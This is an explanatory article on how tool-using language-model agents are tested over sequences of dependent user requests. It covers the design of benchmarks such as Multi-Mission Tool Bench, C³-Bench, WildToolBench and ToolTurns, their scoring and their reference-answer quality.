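# Testing how well tool-using AI agents hold up across sequences of related missions

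## What a multi-mission test of a tool-using agent is

A multi-mission test measures how well an AI agent completes a series of related requests from the same user. The agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and it can use other software to do things like look up a flight, query a database or send an email. Most earlier tests gave the agent one self-contained request at a time, but people usually ask for something, look at the answer and then make another request based on it. An agent that handles the first request well may fail on the next.

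A *mission* is one user request that the agent must complete. A *session* is an ordered series of missions in one conversation or one lasting environment. Researchers also use other words for a mission, such as task, subtask and turn, which makes their results harder to compare.

### How an agent uses tools

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop".

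A tool is functionality that a developer makes available to the model. The developer describes it with a name, a purpose and a list of *parameters*, the information the tool needs to run. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of a weather tool with one parameter, a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in the parameter with "Paris". The tool returns plain text or structured data (25, Celsius), and the model turns it into a sentence for the user.

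The model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the surrounding application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then makes another call or answers the user. This cycle is called the loop, and in a test, the software and settings that run it make up the *harness*.

The *conversation history* is the record that goes back to the model each time. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the user's request followed by the agent's observation, its action and the tool's reply at each step, ending with the latest observation. The agent chooses its next action using this history and any separate memory it keeps. In the same scheme, a tool call produces both a reply and a resulting state of the environment, which is changed by a booking but not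 by a weather lookup. A *dependent mission* is one that the agent cannot complete without the information or changes left behind by an earlier mission.

### A session of four missions

The *action type of a mission* is the kind of response it calls for, which can be one tool call, several tool calls, a clarifying question, or a plain reply without tools. A short session can include all four.

Suppose a user in Dublin is planning a weekend away using an agent that has a forecast tool, a flight search and a restaurant booking tool. The user first asks, "What will the weather be like in Lisbon from 12 to 14 June?" The question contains everything the forecast tool needs, and the mission takes one tool call.

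The user then asks, "How about flights there from Dublin, out on the first day and back on the last?" This mission needs two tool calls, one to search for the outward flight on 12 June and one for the return on 14 June. Neither search depends on the other's result, so the agent can send both at once. The user doesn't name Lisbon or give dates this time, so the agent has to take them from the previous message.

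The next mission is "Book a table for two at a seafood place while we're there, around eight." The history shows that the city is Lisbon, but the couple will be there on both the 12th and the 13th, and the booking tool requires a date. The agent should ask which evening they want, then make the booking once the user answers. Asking which city would be a mistake, as would picking the 12th without checking. This mission takes two user messages, so counting messages is a poor way to count missions.

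Finally the user writes, "Perfect, thank you. It wasn't going to rain, was it?" The forecast from the first mission covers all three days and is still in the history, so the agent can reply without needing to call the forecast tool again.

To test the same abilities one mission at a time, a tester has to rewrite "How about flights there?" as a complete request for flights from Dublin to Lisbon on 12 June, because the question is unclear on its own. The tester has then done the hard part for the agent, which is working out what the user means. An agent could pass all four rewritten missions and still search for flights to the wrong place when it has to interpret "there" itself.

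The single-mission version also doesn't test whether the agent can change its approach between missions. By the time the user says thank you, the agent has used tools to answer three missions in a row, and it should now reply without them. An agent that habitually calls tools could score well on each of the first three missions and then run an unnecessary forecast in response to the thanks.

An agent's own mistakes can also carry over into later missions. If it looked up the wrong Lisbon, the one in Ohio, in the first mission, the flight search may still go well. But when the agent reads the forecast back to the user at the end of the session, it fails again, even though it found the right place in the history. A booking mistake would be worse, because the wrong reservation would exist and a later request to move it by half an hour would change that reservation. Tests of isolated missions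 can't show this because each mission starts fresh. Some multi-mission tests also remove earlier mistakes, by giving every agent a correct record of the earlier missions (a *reference history*) in place of the one it produced itself (its *own history*).

### The main benchmarks

Five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test material with scoring rules, supply most of the recent evidence. Three share a lead author, Peijie Yu of the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) tested 24 models on 1,024 sessions of one to four missions. Together, the sessions cover every possible order of the four action types. In May, the same team tested 49 models in *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) to study what causes the failures. They tried to separate the effects of dependencies between tools, information hidden in earlier missions, and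 the agent's previous actions.

In February 2026, He, Wang and colleagues at Stanford, the University of California, San Diego and other institutions published *MemoryArena*, which has 701 longer chains, averaging about seven missions each, for agents that carry a memory from one mission to the next. The paper uses "session" for a single mission, so its "multi-session task" is one session in the sense used here. In April, Yu, Liu and colleagues at Tencent and King's College London published *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, which scored 57 models on WildToolBench, a set of 256 four-mission sessions that imitate patterns in the logs of real users. The newest of the five papers is *ToolTurns*, published in November 2026 by Gholami, King and Flanigan at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It put nine agents through 2,620 sessions in which a simulated user opens with a deliberately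 vague request, then makes up two follow-ups in response to what the agent has told it.

WildToolBench shows how much accuracy on single missions can mislead. Its best model by *session accuracy*, the share of sessions in which every mission is correct, was Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking. That model completed 78% of opening missions, which have no history behind them. If it had kept up that rate and success on one mission had no bearing on success on another, it would have completed about 37% of the four-mission sessions (0.78⁴), but it completed only 14.5%. Most of the difference comes from the decline in its *position curve*, the accuracy on each successive mission, which fell from 78% to 64%, 52% and 50%.

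The leading models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. ToolTurns includes a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the gap persists. Opus 4.8 resolved 69.6% of missions, the best result of the nine, but it resolved all three missions in only 39.8% of sessions. Every agent that Gholami and colleagues tested scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request.

The benchmarks also show the same problems as the Lisbon session. On the WildToolBench missions that depended on information from much earlier in the conversation, no model exceeded 50%. In the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the action type changed more often within a session, in some cases by as much as 30%. They attributed part of this to the influence of earlier replies, because a model that had just called a tool tended to call one again. On mistakes that carry forward, He and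 colleagues found that success rates declined along the chain for every kind of memory they tried. They suggest that small errors in the agent's understanding of the situation build up until they dominate its later decisions, though this explanation is an interpretation of the curves.

### Robustness, and two kinds of agent

These tests measure what is usually called robustness. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its general definition from an international standard, which defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For a tool-using agent in a session, the missions are the circumstances that vary, so *robustness* here means accuracy that holds as missions accumulate, depend on each other and change type. This is separate from resistance to malicious attack. Yu and colleagues describe "attack concepts" in C³-Bench, but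 they label them "non-security-focused".

An agent's accuracy can hold steady across requests and still be low, so anyone choosing an agent needs to know both how accurate it is and how much its accuracy falls. In ToolTurns, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 percentage points between the opening request and the second follow-up, the smallest drop of the nine agents. It also started lowest, at 57.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6.1 points and still finished 13 points ahead of it. Gholami and colleagues rightly decline to treat the smaller drop as evidence of greater skill in conversation.

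Many of these comparisons sort agents into two groups. A *general agent* runs on a broadly trained language model, such as GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek-R1, that can call tools among many other things. A *specialised agent* runs on a model that its developers have trained further, mainly to call tools. The specialised models that appear most often are ToolACE, xLAM, Hammer and watt-tool. Many of them are small, yet in Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues found that ToolACE, with 8 billion parameters, came close to some far larger general models in overall accuracy. They also reported that specialised agents matched the stronger general ones on single missions but lost accuracy faster as missions accumulated. If that is right, a developer who picks a specialised model for its single-mission scores will find it less accurate than expected over a sequence of missions.

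A measured fall in accuracy can have several causes. The agent may have lost track of the city or the date. The later missions may be harder, as Yu and colleagues say in WildToolBench of sessions where the action type changes often. The scoring may also be wrong. The language model that judged answers in ToolTurns saw only the tool replies from the current mission, so a correct answer that reused a fact from an earlier mission could look unsupported. Gholami and colleagues have not established how much of the decline this explains. The same doubts apply to the reported gap between specialised and general agents. Specialised agents may fall further because narrow training left them worse at following a conversation, or because something in the test, such as an unfamiliar format for tool calls, affects them more as the session goes on.

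## Choosing the missions, their order and their dependence on each other

Each of the four missions in the Lisbon session had a different action type, and every mission after the first depended on an earlier one. Anyone building a set of sessions has to decide how often each type should occur, in which orders the types should appear, and how the missions should depend on each other.

### The four action types

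The three benchmarks led by Peijie Yu sort missions into *single-tool*, *multi-tool*, *chat* (a plain reply) and *clarifying* ones. A clarifying mission includes any tool calls that the user's answer makes possible.

Chat and clarifying missions need careful definitions. In *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), chat includes requests that none of the available tools can serve. If the only population tool covers Denmark and the user asks about Sweden, the agent should reply without calling it. For clarifying missions, the tester must decide which missing values the agent may fill in itself. In C³-Bench, it may work out a country code, the rough coordinates of a named city, or a date from today's date, but it must ask for an ID. For example, one user wants a library and a city hall marked on a map but doesn't give the map's ID, so the agent has to ask for it before placing the markers.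 Under looser rules, some clarifying missions would count as ordinary tool missions, so scores on clarifying missions are comparable only between benchmarks with the same rules.

Multi-tool missions come in three forms:

- **Parallel:** no call needs another's result. A teacher in C³-Bench asks for the definition, example sentences, pronunciation and pictures of the word "innovation", and the agent can send all four lookups at once.
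- **Serial:** each call has to wait for the one before. To describe Nyungwe Forest National Park in Rwanda, the agent first searches for the park's ID and then uses the ID to fetch the details.
- **Mixed:** some calls can run together and others must wait. An agent could check the weather in three cities at once, but it needs all three forecasts before it can book a flight to the sunniest.

A benchmark can balance the four action types and still have very few missions of one form. WildToolBench has 256 multi-tool missions, but every score that Yu and colleagues report for the serial missions is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests there were only 16 of these. If so, each one changes a model's score by 6.25 percentage points.

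### Covering every order

The *mission switching space* is the set of all possible orders of action types for a given number of missions. Each mission can have any of four types, so two missions have 4 × 4 = 16 possible orders, and N missions have 4ᴺ. In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues covered every order for sessions of one to four missions, with 256 test entries at each length.

| Missions in the session | Possible orders | Test entries | Entries per order |
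|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| Total | 340 | 1,024 | |

At length four, each order occurs only once. If an agent fails the session that runs chat, single-tool, clarifying and then multi-tool missions, the cause may be the order or something else that makes that session hard. One entry isn't enough to tell which, and the four entries per order at length three aren't much better.

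The tester can still pool the results. Each of the 16 possible pairs of action types fills the last two places in 16 entries at length two, 16 at length three and 16 at length four, or 48 in all. The tester can use these to check whether an agent is worse at clarifying questions straight after a tool call than straight after a chat, but with 48 entries for each pair and accuracy around 50%, the gap has to reach about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

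Yu and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at four missions. The first is that the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 1,024 for five missions to 16,384 for seven, the average length of a chain in MemoryArena. The second is that accuracy had already fallen so fast that they saw no immediate need for longer sessions. The second reason is weaker, because stronger models' accuracy has more room to fall further and a short session can't show where the decline ends. In WildToolBench, Gemini 2.0 Thinking's accuracy barely fell between the third mission and the fourth, and only longer sessions could show whether it had levelled off.

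For longer sessions, covering every pair of consecutive action types at least once needs fewer sessions than covering every order. A four-mission session contains three such pairs, so six well-chosen sessions can cover all 16. With seven missions per session, three sessions are enough. The tester would need to repeat each pair many times to get usable scores, but the number of sessions no longer grows exponentially with their length. However, this design may miss effects that take several missions to build up, such as a habit of calling tools that sets in after three tool missions in a row.

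### Counting the changes of type

C³-Bench also has a measure of how changeable a session is. *Policy transition frequency* is the number of times the action type changes between one mission and the next:

PTF = Σ [Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁], for i from 1 to N − 1

Here Aᵢ is the action type of mission i, and each bracket equals 1 if the two types differ and 0 if they match. The missions in the Lisbon session are single-tool, multi-tool, clarifying and chat, in that order. The type changes after each of the first three missions, so the frequency is 3. A session of single-tool, single-tool, multi-tool and multi-tool missions has a frequency of 1, because the type changes only between the second and third missions.

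The measure is crude because it treats a change from chat to clarifying the same as a change from single-tool to multi-tool. It also does not count a change from a parallel mission to a serial one, since both are multi-tool.

Full coverage also produces uneven numbers of steady and changeable sessions. The number of orders with exactly k changes is 4 × C(N − 1, k) × 3ᵏ, because there are four choices for the first mission, C(N − 1, k) ways to place k changes among the N − 1 steps, and three possible new types at each change. For four missions, this gives 4 orders with no change, 36 with one, 108 with two and 108 with three. A tester who runs each four-mission order once would therefore be comparing four completely steady sessions with 108 of the most changeable ones.

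### How one mission depends on another

A mission can depend on an earlier one in at least four ways.

**Omitted information.** The user leaves out something the conversation has already supplied. In one C³-Bench example, a user gets a poor weekend forecast for Chicago and asks the agent to check Las Vegas. The agent has to infer that the user wants the Las Vegas forecast for the same weekend.

A mission can depend on an earlier one by reference, when the user points back with a word such as "its" or "there". After a question about New York, "What are its top recommended attractions?" makes sense only if the agent connects "its" to the city. The user may also refer to the agent's reply, for example by asking for more on "the second point".

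**Information from a distant mission.** The missing information comes from further back in the session, with other missions in between. In the Lisbon session, the closing question about rain depended on the forecast from three missions earlier. WildToolBench counts information as distant when it is more than two user messages back. This kind of dependence can't occur early in a session, so it is more common in later missions, which is one reason agents' accuracy on them may be lower.

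A mission can depend on how an earlier one **changed the state of the environment**. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer services where they have to book, modify and cancel. A user can only cancel a booking that exists. The older benchmark *ToolSandbox* has a related feature, which *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes as "implicit tool state dependencies".

The three benchmarks led by Yu have labels for the first three kinds but none for changed state:

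| Kind of dependence | Multi-Mission Tool Bench | C³-Bench | WildToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | Ellipsis | Omit | Partial information |
| Reference | Implicit understanding | Reference | Coreferential reference |
| Distant mission | Long-term memory | Long-context | Long-range dependency |
| Changed state | – | – | – |

One example in C³-Bench shows what can go wrong without a working environment. A user has 20 dragon helms, items from a computer game, and asks for help selling them. After the agent sells 20, the user says, "Sell 10 more." Yu and colleagues present this as a case of reference, where the agent has to remember which item the user means. But if the user had only 20 helms, none are left, and the sale would fail if the tool were connected to a real inventory.

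The published scores support the match between the first two columns of labels. Mistral Large scores 35.24% on both "implicit understanding" in Multi-Mission Tool Bench and "reference" in one of the C³-Bench settings, and its scores for the other two kinds also agree to two decimal places. WildToolBench's definitions fit the table, but it gives the specialised model ToolACE2-8B a "Ref" score of 56.2%, which matches the model's C³-Bench score for omitted information (56.25%) and not the one for reference (49.86%). One of the papers has probably swapped the two labels, so comparing those scores across papers is risky.

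The distinction between omission and reference is unclear. "Sell 10 more" contains no pronoun, and WildToolBench's definition of coreference includes ellipsis, which is a form of omission. A tester who can't apply the distinction consistently would do better to merge the two and keep distant information and changed state as separate categories.

### Dependence between tools is a different matter

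Serial and mixed missions also involve dependence, but between tool calls inside one mission. Yu and colleagues distinguish two forms in the prompt they used to plan the tool calls in C³-Bench. In a *parameter dependence*, one tool's output, such as the park's ID, is another's input. In a *logical dependence*, no value passes between the tools but the order still matters, as when an agent should check that a restaurant is open before booking a table.

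A mission can depend on earlier missions without its tool calls depending on each other, and the reverse is also possible. The Lisbon flight searches didn't depend on each other, but both needed the city and dates from the first mission. The request about Nyungwe Forest takes two calls in sequence but needs nothing from earlier missions, so it could open a session. The tester needs to label each mission for both kinds of dependence, because an agent that fails a serial mission may be bad at chaining tools, while one that fails a dependent mission may have misread the user.

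Yu and colleagues accept that the two difficulties can occur in the same test case, but say they can be told apart across the whole dataset. That works for parallel missions because there are many of them. But if there are only 16 serial missions, dividing them among openings and three kinds of dependence leaves about four in each group.

### The comparison with BFCL V3

The closest earlier benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao, Yan and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Its first two versions tested separate requests. According to the developers' page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 3 added conversations with several turns and steps, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

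Yu and colleagues report that BFCL V3 covers 39.7% of the mission switching space and that only 15.7% of its missions are related to earlier ones. They describe the first figure as a share of the 256 possible four-mission orders, but no whole number of those orders gives 39.7%. The figure does match 135 of the 340 possible orders of one to four missions. Yu and colleagues also made a rival benchmark, which they designed to score 100% on both measures.

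Other descriptions of BFCL suggest that the comparison is too harsh in places. Yu and colleagues mark BFCL V3 as having no serial multi-tool missions, but Patil and colleagues say that BFCL tests reasoning in a "stateful multi-step agentic setting". *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, also describes BFCL's multi-turn set as a test of context, state changes and sequential tool use. The WildToolBench paper contradicts itself on this point, saying in its text that BFCL V3 assesses sequential steps but indicating in a table that it does not.

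The 15.7% figure may also be too low for a tester who cares about state, because Yu and colleagues base their criticism on whether a mission needs *information* from the earlier dialogue. According to *RC-GRPO*, BFCL's environments include a simulated file system with commands for changing directory and moving files. If one mission moves a file and the next asks for a search inside that file, giving its full new location, the second request can be understood without the earlier dialogue but will still fail if the move failed.

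BFCL also includes tasks, missing from the newer benchmarks, in which some tools are unavailable at first and appear later in the conversation, so the agent has to notice that its options have changed. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists these tasks as one of four multi-turn categories, along with a base set, one with missing parameters, and one with large amounts of irrelevant data.

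The best-supported claim is the narrow one that Multi-Mission Tool Bench systematically varies the order of action types, unlike BFCL V3.

### Every order, or the orders that users produce?

WildToolBench argues that tests should be hard in the same ways that real users are. Yu and colleagues studied user logs and concluded that people bundle several small requests into one, leave out what they have already said, and switch between requests, follow-up questions and chat. They modelled the test missions on real messages, and cite earlier research in which 80% of users asked follow-up questions and might change or omit earlier information.

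This is a good reason to include dependent missions, but it doesn't show how to order them. The logs shaped what WildToolBench's simulated users ask and how they phrase it, but the order of its missions seems to come from the same balanced design as C³-Bench. Yu and colleagues say they aimed partly to cover all transitions between types, and the set has 256 four-mission sessions, one for each possible order. GPT-4o's scores on the four action types also match its C³-Bench scores to two decimal places (60.16%, 41.80%, 39.45% and 78.13%). The two benchmarks therefore seem to share most or all of their missions, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

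In a balanced design, the action type changes at three out of four steps on average, and a quarter of all missions leave out information the agent has to ask for. A session of four clarifying missions in a row counts as much as a session of four simple lookups. Few products are likely to have users who behave this way. For example, someone comparing forecasts for a holiday might make five single-tool requests and then say thank you.

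A balanced set is still better for finding weaknesses, because a sample of real sessions might contain hardly any examples of a rare but difficult change of type. But it predicts poorly how often an agent will satisfy its users. A tester who has logs can partly correct for this by weighting each order or pair of types by its frequency in real use, but the correction fails where the balanced set has few sessions. If most real sessions never change type, the weighted score will depend mainly on the four sessions that stay with one type. It makes more sense to cover every pair of types, add extra sessions in the most common orders in the logs, and report the two sets separately.

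A tester can combine services as well as action types. Winata and colleagues combine 11 services, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, into 14 multi-service scenarios. A company whose agent works across several departments may learn more from this design, although it doesn't guarantee every possible change of action type.

### Starting from the tool sequence

Tests can't cover every sequence of individual tools, since ten tools allow ten million sequences of seven calls. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sample them, called TASTE, which starts with a tool sequence and writes a situation to fit. Test writers usually invent the situation first and then work out which tools it needs, and Keren and colleagues argue that this keeps producing the same few combinations.

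A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool based on the previous two. A language model judges whether each sequence could plausibly occur, and the statistical model learns from both the accepted and the rejected ones, for example to avoid modifying a reservation after cancelling it. In the airline domain, the language model judged 86.7% of its sequences plausible after training, compared with 6.7% when it picked tools at random. TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones together and keeps a typical one from each group. A language model turns each of these into a full task, and an agent given partial hints checks that the task can be solved. Finally, TASTE makes the task harder by making the simulated user vaguer or less cooperative and adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

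Keren and colleagues used TASTE to extend τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The new tasks had more varied tool sequences, with the average difference between sequences rising by up to 124%. In 33 comparisons of single-attempt scores, 31 scores fell, one stayed the same and one rose. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 82% to 56% on airline tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecoms tasks. The steepest relative fall was 74%, for a Qwen model that went from 50% to 13%. The paper's headline figure of an 80% fall uses a stricter measure, which requires the agent to succeed in all three attempts at a task.

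TASTE makes tasks harder as well as changing which tool sequences they cover, so these drops don't show that agents struggle with unfamiliar sequences. Keren and colleagues found that success was 36% to 55% lower after the final hardening step, even though the tool sequences stayed the same. That drop is as large as many of the drops from the original benchmark, so difficult customers and decoys may explain most of the difference.

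TASTE varies the order of tools within one customer's conversation, not the order of missions in a session. But Multi-Mission Tool Bench is built similarly, by fixing the action types first and then writing requests to match. TASTE adds a plausibility check, which a tester who wants sessions of seven or more missions could borrow by sampling orders of action types and discarding those that real users would be unlikely to produce.

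## Building the tools, the users and the reference answers

Besides an order of action types, a session needs tools for the agent to call, a user who writes the messages, and a reference answer for each mission. A fault in any of these can make a correct agent fail, and when missions depend on each other, one fault can make several scores wrong.

### Tool descriptions

The three benchmarks led by Peijie Yu share a catalogue of tools. Yu and colleagues took it from a public list of APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. They used only the 400 tool lists that an earlier benchmark, ToolAlpaca, had used. These lists contain about 1,600 tools in 50 categories.

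Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tool descriptions to add missing limits. For example, one set of three functions reported the weather only in Spain, but their descriptions didn't mention Spain. If a user asked about Paris, the agent couldn't know that the tool didn't cover it, and would fail the mission for making a call that the description allowed. They also added more complex parameters, such as lists and fixed sets of options, and five specialists in LLM agents reviewed the results.

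### Simulated and recorded replies

A description tells the agent how to call a tool, but the benchmark must also supply the tool's reply. In Yu's benchmarks, a language model generates a plausible reply to each call. This is practical for 1,600 tools, but nothing keeps the replies consistent. A simulated hotel search could return a room at €120 in one mission and the same room at €95 in the next. Yu and colleagues limit the problem by generating the replies once, having experts inspect them, and giving every agent the same record. However, a sensible call that nobody foresaw has no recorded reply. A tester can look for such calls by checking whether several strong agents fail a mission with the same unexpected call.

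Recorded replies are more realistic. ToolTurns uses StableToolBench, a store of past replies from services on the RapidAPI marketplace. When an agent makes a call that isn't in the store, a language model, Qwen3-32B, generates the reply. The same model also simulates the user.

Some replies in this system only describe what a service is for and contain no data. Gholami and colleagues found such text in 154 of 70,740 scored missions, and the agent received nothing better in only 20 of those. They conclude that gaps in the store don't explain the agents' failures. But they can't detect invented replies that look like real data with this count. To find those, a tester would have to log which replies came from the store and compare the agents' accuracy with and without invented ones.

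### Working software

The alternative is to build software that keeps track of what the agent does, so that an item added to a shopping cart stays there. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides 315 tools, about half of which belong to seven applications for tasks such as messaging, shopping, booking flights and trading shares. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They also depend on each other, so before sending a message the agent may have to look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact.

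A single number, the *seed*, determines what each application contains at the start and which calls fail. Testers can change the seed to give the agent different contacts, messages and errors, or reuse it to repeat the conditions exactly.

Scoring compares the final state of the software with the correct one. Let T be the number of items that should change, M the number the agent changed correctly, and M_b the number it changed but should have left alone. The completion rate is M/T and the misbehaving rate is M_b/T. The agent passes only if the completion rate is 1 and the misbehaving rate is 0.

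The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 55.31% of the 47 missions. Three volunteers, who used the same tools through typed commands, averaged 93.61%. Gemini made 85.79% of the required changes on average. This implies that it made about two thirds of them in the missions it failed. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. With so few missions, each one accounts for just over two percentage points of the score.

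ComplexMCP gives the agent one instruction at a time, so it doesn't test sessions. The most widespread failure Li and colleagues found was that agents tended to assume the software started out empty. In one example, the cart already held a banana, and the agent added the new item and checked out without looking. Earlier missions in a session also leave things behind, so an agent with this habit would do worse as the session went on.

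Agents also gave up after errors they could have recovered from. GPT-5.1 passed only 19% of missions and averaged 2.6 valid calls on each, compared with Gemini's 10.2. Tests with simulated replies will miss this weakness unless the simulator also produces errors.

The benchmark also shows the risk of trimming the list of tools. The descriptions of all the tools take up about 30,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, and the model receives them again at every step. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, its pass rate fell to 13%. They suggest that this search misses tools that the request doesn't mention but the agent needs first, such as the one for lifting a block. Letting Gemini search for more tools as it worked brought its pass rate back up to 37%.

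Working software can also have bugs. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. Their automatic checker missed most of the defects they planted to test it, so the tools may have other defects.

The telecoms part of τ²-Bench has a defect in its tool for adding mobile data. The tool should refuse if the customer's line is suspended, but someone had disabled that check. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. They then built 1,120 test runs around this defect. The scoring program passed every run that topped up a suspended line and failed the runs that used a repaired tool. None of the benchmark's reference answers triggers the defect, so it affects only agents that take a different route.

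MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records, has a more serious problem. When an agent tries to add or change a record, it receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but nothing changes. The benchmark's developers chose this design and explain it in their paper, but the agent isn't told. This does little harm while the scoring checks only the content of the request. In a session, however, a later mission that looked up the new record would find nothing, and the agent would seem to have failed at the earlier one. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this problem by reading the code. In the other three benchmarks, they also ran the tools and compared the data before and after each call to see whether the result matched the tool's description, mainly to confirm defects they had already noticed. Before running any agents, a tester should make the same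 comparison for every tool that changes data.

### Writing the missions

Yu and colleagues generate missions with a language model that plays five roles:

- The **user** proposes each mission and answers the agent's questions.
- The **planner** decides which tools to call and in what order, or whether to call any.
- The **tool** makes up the replies.
- The **AI** speaks to the user, either to ask for missing details or to report the result.
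- The **checker** looks for errors in the format and order of the planner's calls.

In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, one model fills all five roles. For C³-Bench, the team used a randomly chosen model from Tencent's HunYuan series to write each user's questions, and HunYuan-TurboS for the other roles.

The program first writes a set of tools and an action type into the user's prompt. For a single-tool mission, the user must write five requests that each need exactly one call to a given tool. Each request must include every required parameter without naming the tool, and the five must differ in tone, length and sentence structure. Experts pick the best request and revise it, and the other roles then carry out the mission.

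For each later mission, the prompt also contains the conversation so far and the kind of dependence the new mission should have. In C³-Bench, the prompt also includes one of 22 sample follow-ups. The model writes three candidates, and experts again choose one and rewrite it.

The rewriting matters because the model makes its users' requests too complete. In an example from WildToolBench, the user first asks about today's weather in Beijing and then writes, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed this to "How about Shanghai?" An agent could answer the model's version without having seen the conversation, but the rewrite makes the mission dependent, because the agent has to work out that the user wants today's weather. A tester can check for this fault by giving an agent each later mission without the history. If the agent succeeds, the mission probably isn't dependent.

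### Checking the reference answers

The planner's calls become the reference answers after experts correct them. For C³-Bench, Yu and colleagues report the share of correct data after each stage of checking. They give the same five figures for WildToolBench, with a different procedure:

| Correct | C³-Bench | WildToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Before any checks | Before any checks |
| 78% | Annotators check their own single missions | After one round of review |
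| 86% | Annotators check their own whole sessions | After two rounds |
| 94% | Pairs of annotators check each other's work | After three rounds |
| 100% | A senior expert reviews disputed cases and a random 10% of the rest | After four rounds |

In each WildToolBench round, experts reviewed a random 20% of the data, and Yu and colleagues say they continued until someone had checked every item. Four rounds with one sample each would cover at most 80% of the data, so if both statements are true, some rounds must have included more than one sample. The two benchmarks seem to overlap heavily, so the table probably contains two descriptions of the same checking process.

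More than a third of the model's unchecked output was wrong, so a tester who skips expert review should expect many bad reference answers.

The final 100% is harder to interpret. The earlier percentages make most sense as agreement with the finished version, and if so, the last one has to be 100%. It would then show that the team had no remaining disagreements, but they could all have missed the same mistakes or agreed on rules that an outsider would reject. For example, someone who disagreed with the team about which missing values an agent may fill in would count some of the team's reference answers as wrong.

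The sampling in C³-Bench could also miss errors. If the senior expert checked about 100 approved items and found nothing wrong, the true error rate among all approved items could still be as high as 3%. At 3% per mission, about 11% of four-mission sessions would contain at least one wrong reference answer (1 − 0.97⁴), so a perfect agent would score only about 89% on session accuracy.

Checking every record removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents behave safely, five of its authors reviewed all 1,000 records and reversed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. But they were checking their own team's work, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to get right than a series of tool calls.

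### What outside audits have found

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 results from BFCL, τ²-Bench and two MCP tool benchmarks, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 results (18.5%). Some agents had been failed despite doing what the user wanted, and others had been passed without doing it.

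Wrong reference answers account for only part of the 18.5%. Other causes include scoring programs that accept only one route to the goal and language models that judge answers badly. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because the same paper introduces their own benchmark as a more accurate replacement.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits benchmarks in a related field, that of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of 150 missions that five benchmarks had marked as failed, 15.3% should not have counted as failures. The scoring was wrong in 10.7%, and the mission itself was broken in 4.7%. The audit didn't look at passes, so it can't show how often benchmarks wrongly marked missions as passed.

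Neither audit covers Yu's benchmarks, so these rates are only a rough guide to what an outsider would find there. Vaghasiya's experts spent about 11 minutes on each result. At that pace, reviewing one agent's 1,024 missions in WildToolBench would take around 180 hours. A tester with less time could start with the missions that every strong agent fails, since a wrong reference answer is a likely cause, and add a random sample to catch undeserved passes.

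A language model can also flag reference answers for a person to check. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that researchers using ConFETTI, a set of 506 tool-calling conversations, noticed wrong reference answers in it. They asked GPT-5 to flag suspicious entries and suggest corrections, and a person then accepted, rejected or edited each suggestion. The checking model shouldn't be one of those under test, because its corrections may favour its own way of answering.

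### Fixed messages or a simulated user

In Yu's benchmarks, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so every agent gets the same test and the tester can repeat it exactly. But a fixed message can stop making sense if the agent's reply differs from what the message's author expected, and the logs then show a user who seems to ignore the agent. "Please elaborate on the second point" is no use if the agent gave a single paragraph, and an agent that asks a reasonable but unexpected question won't get a suitable answer.

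A simulated user can respond to what the agent said. In one ToolTurns session, the user opens with "I heard there's a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The simulator also has four details that the message leaves out: NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. It reveals them when the agent asks. It has no access to the agent's tool calls. It is instructed to write follow-ups that need only one tool operation, so ToolTurns doesn't vary the action type as Yu's benchmarks do.

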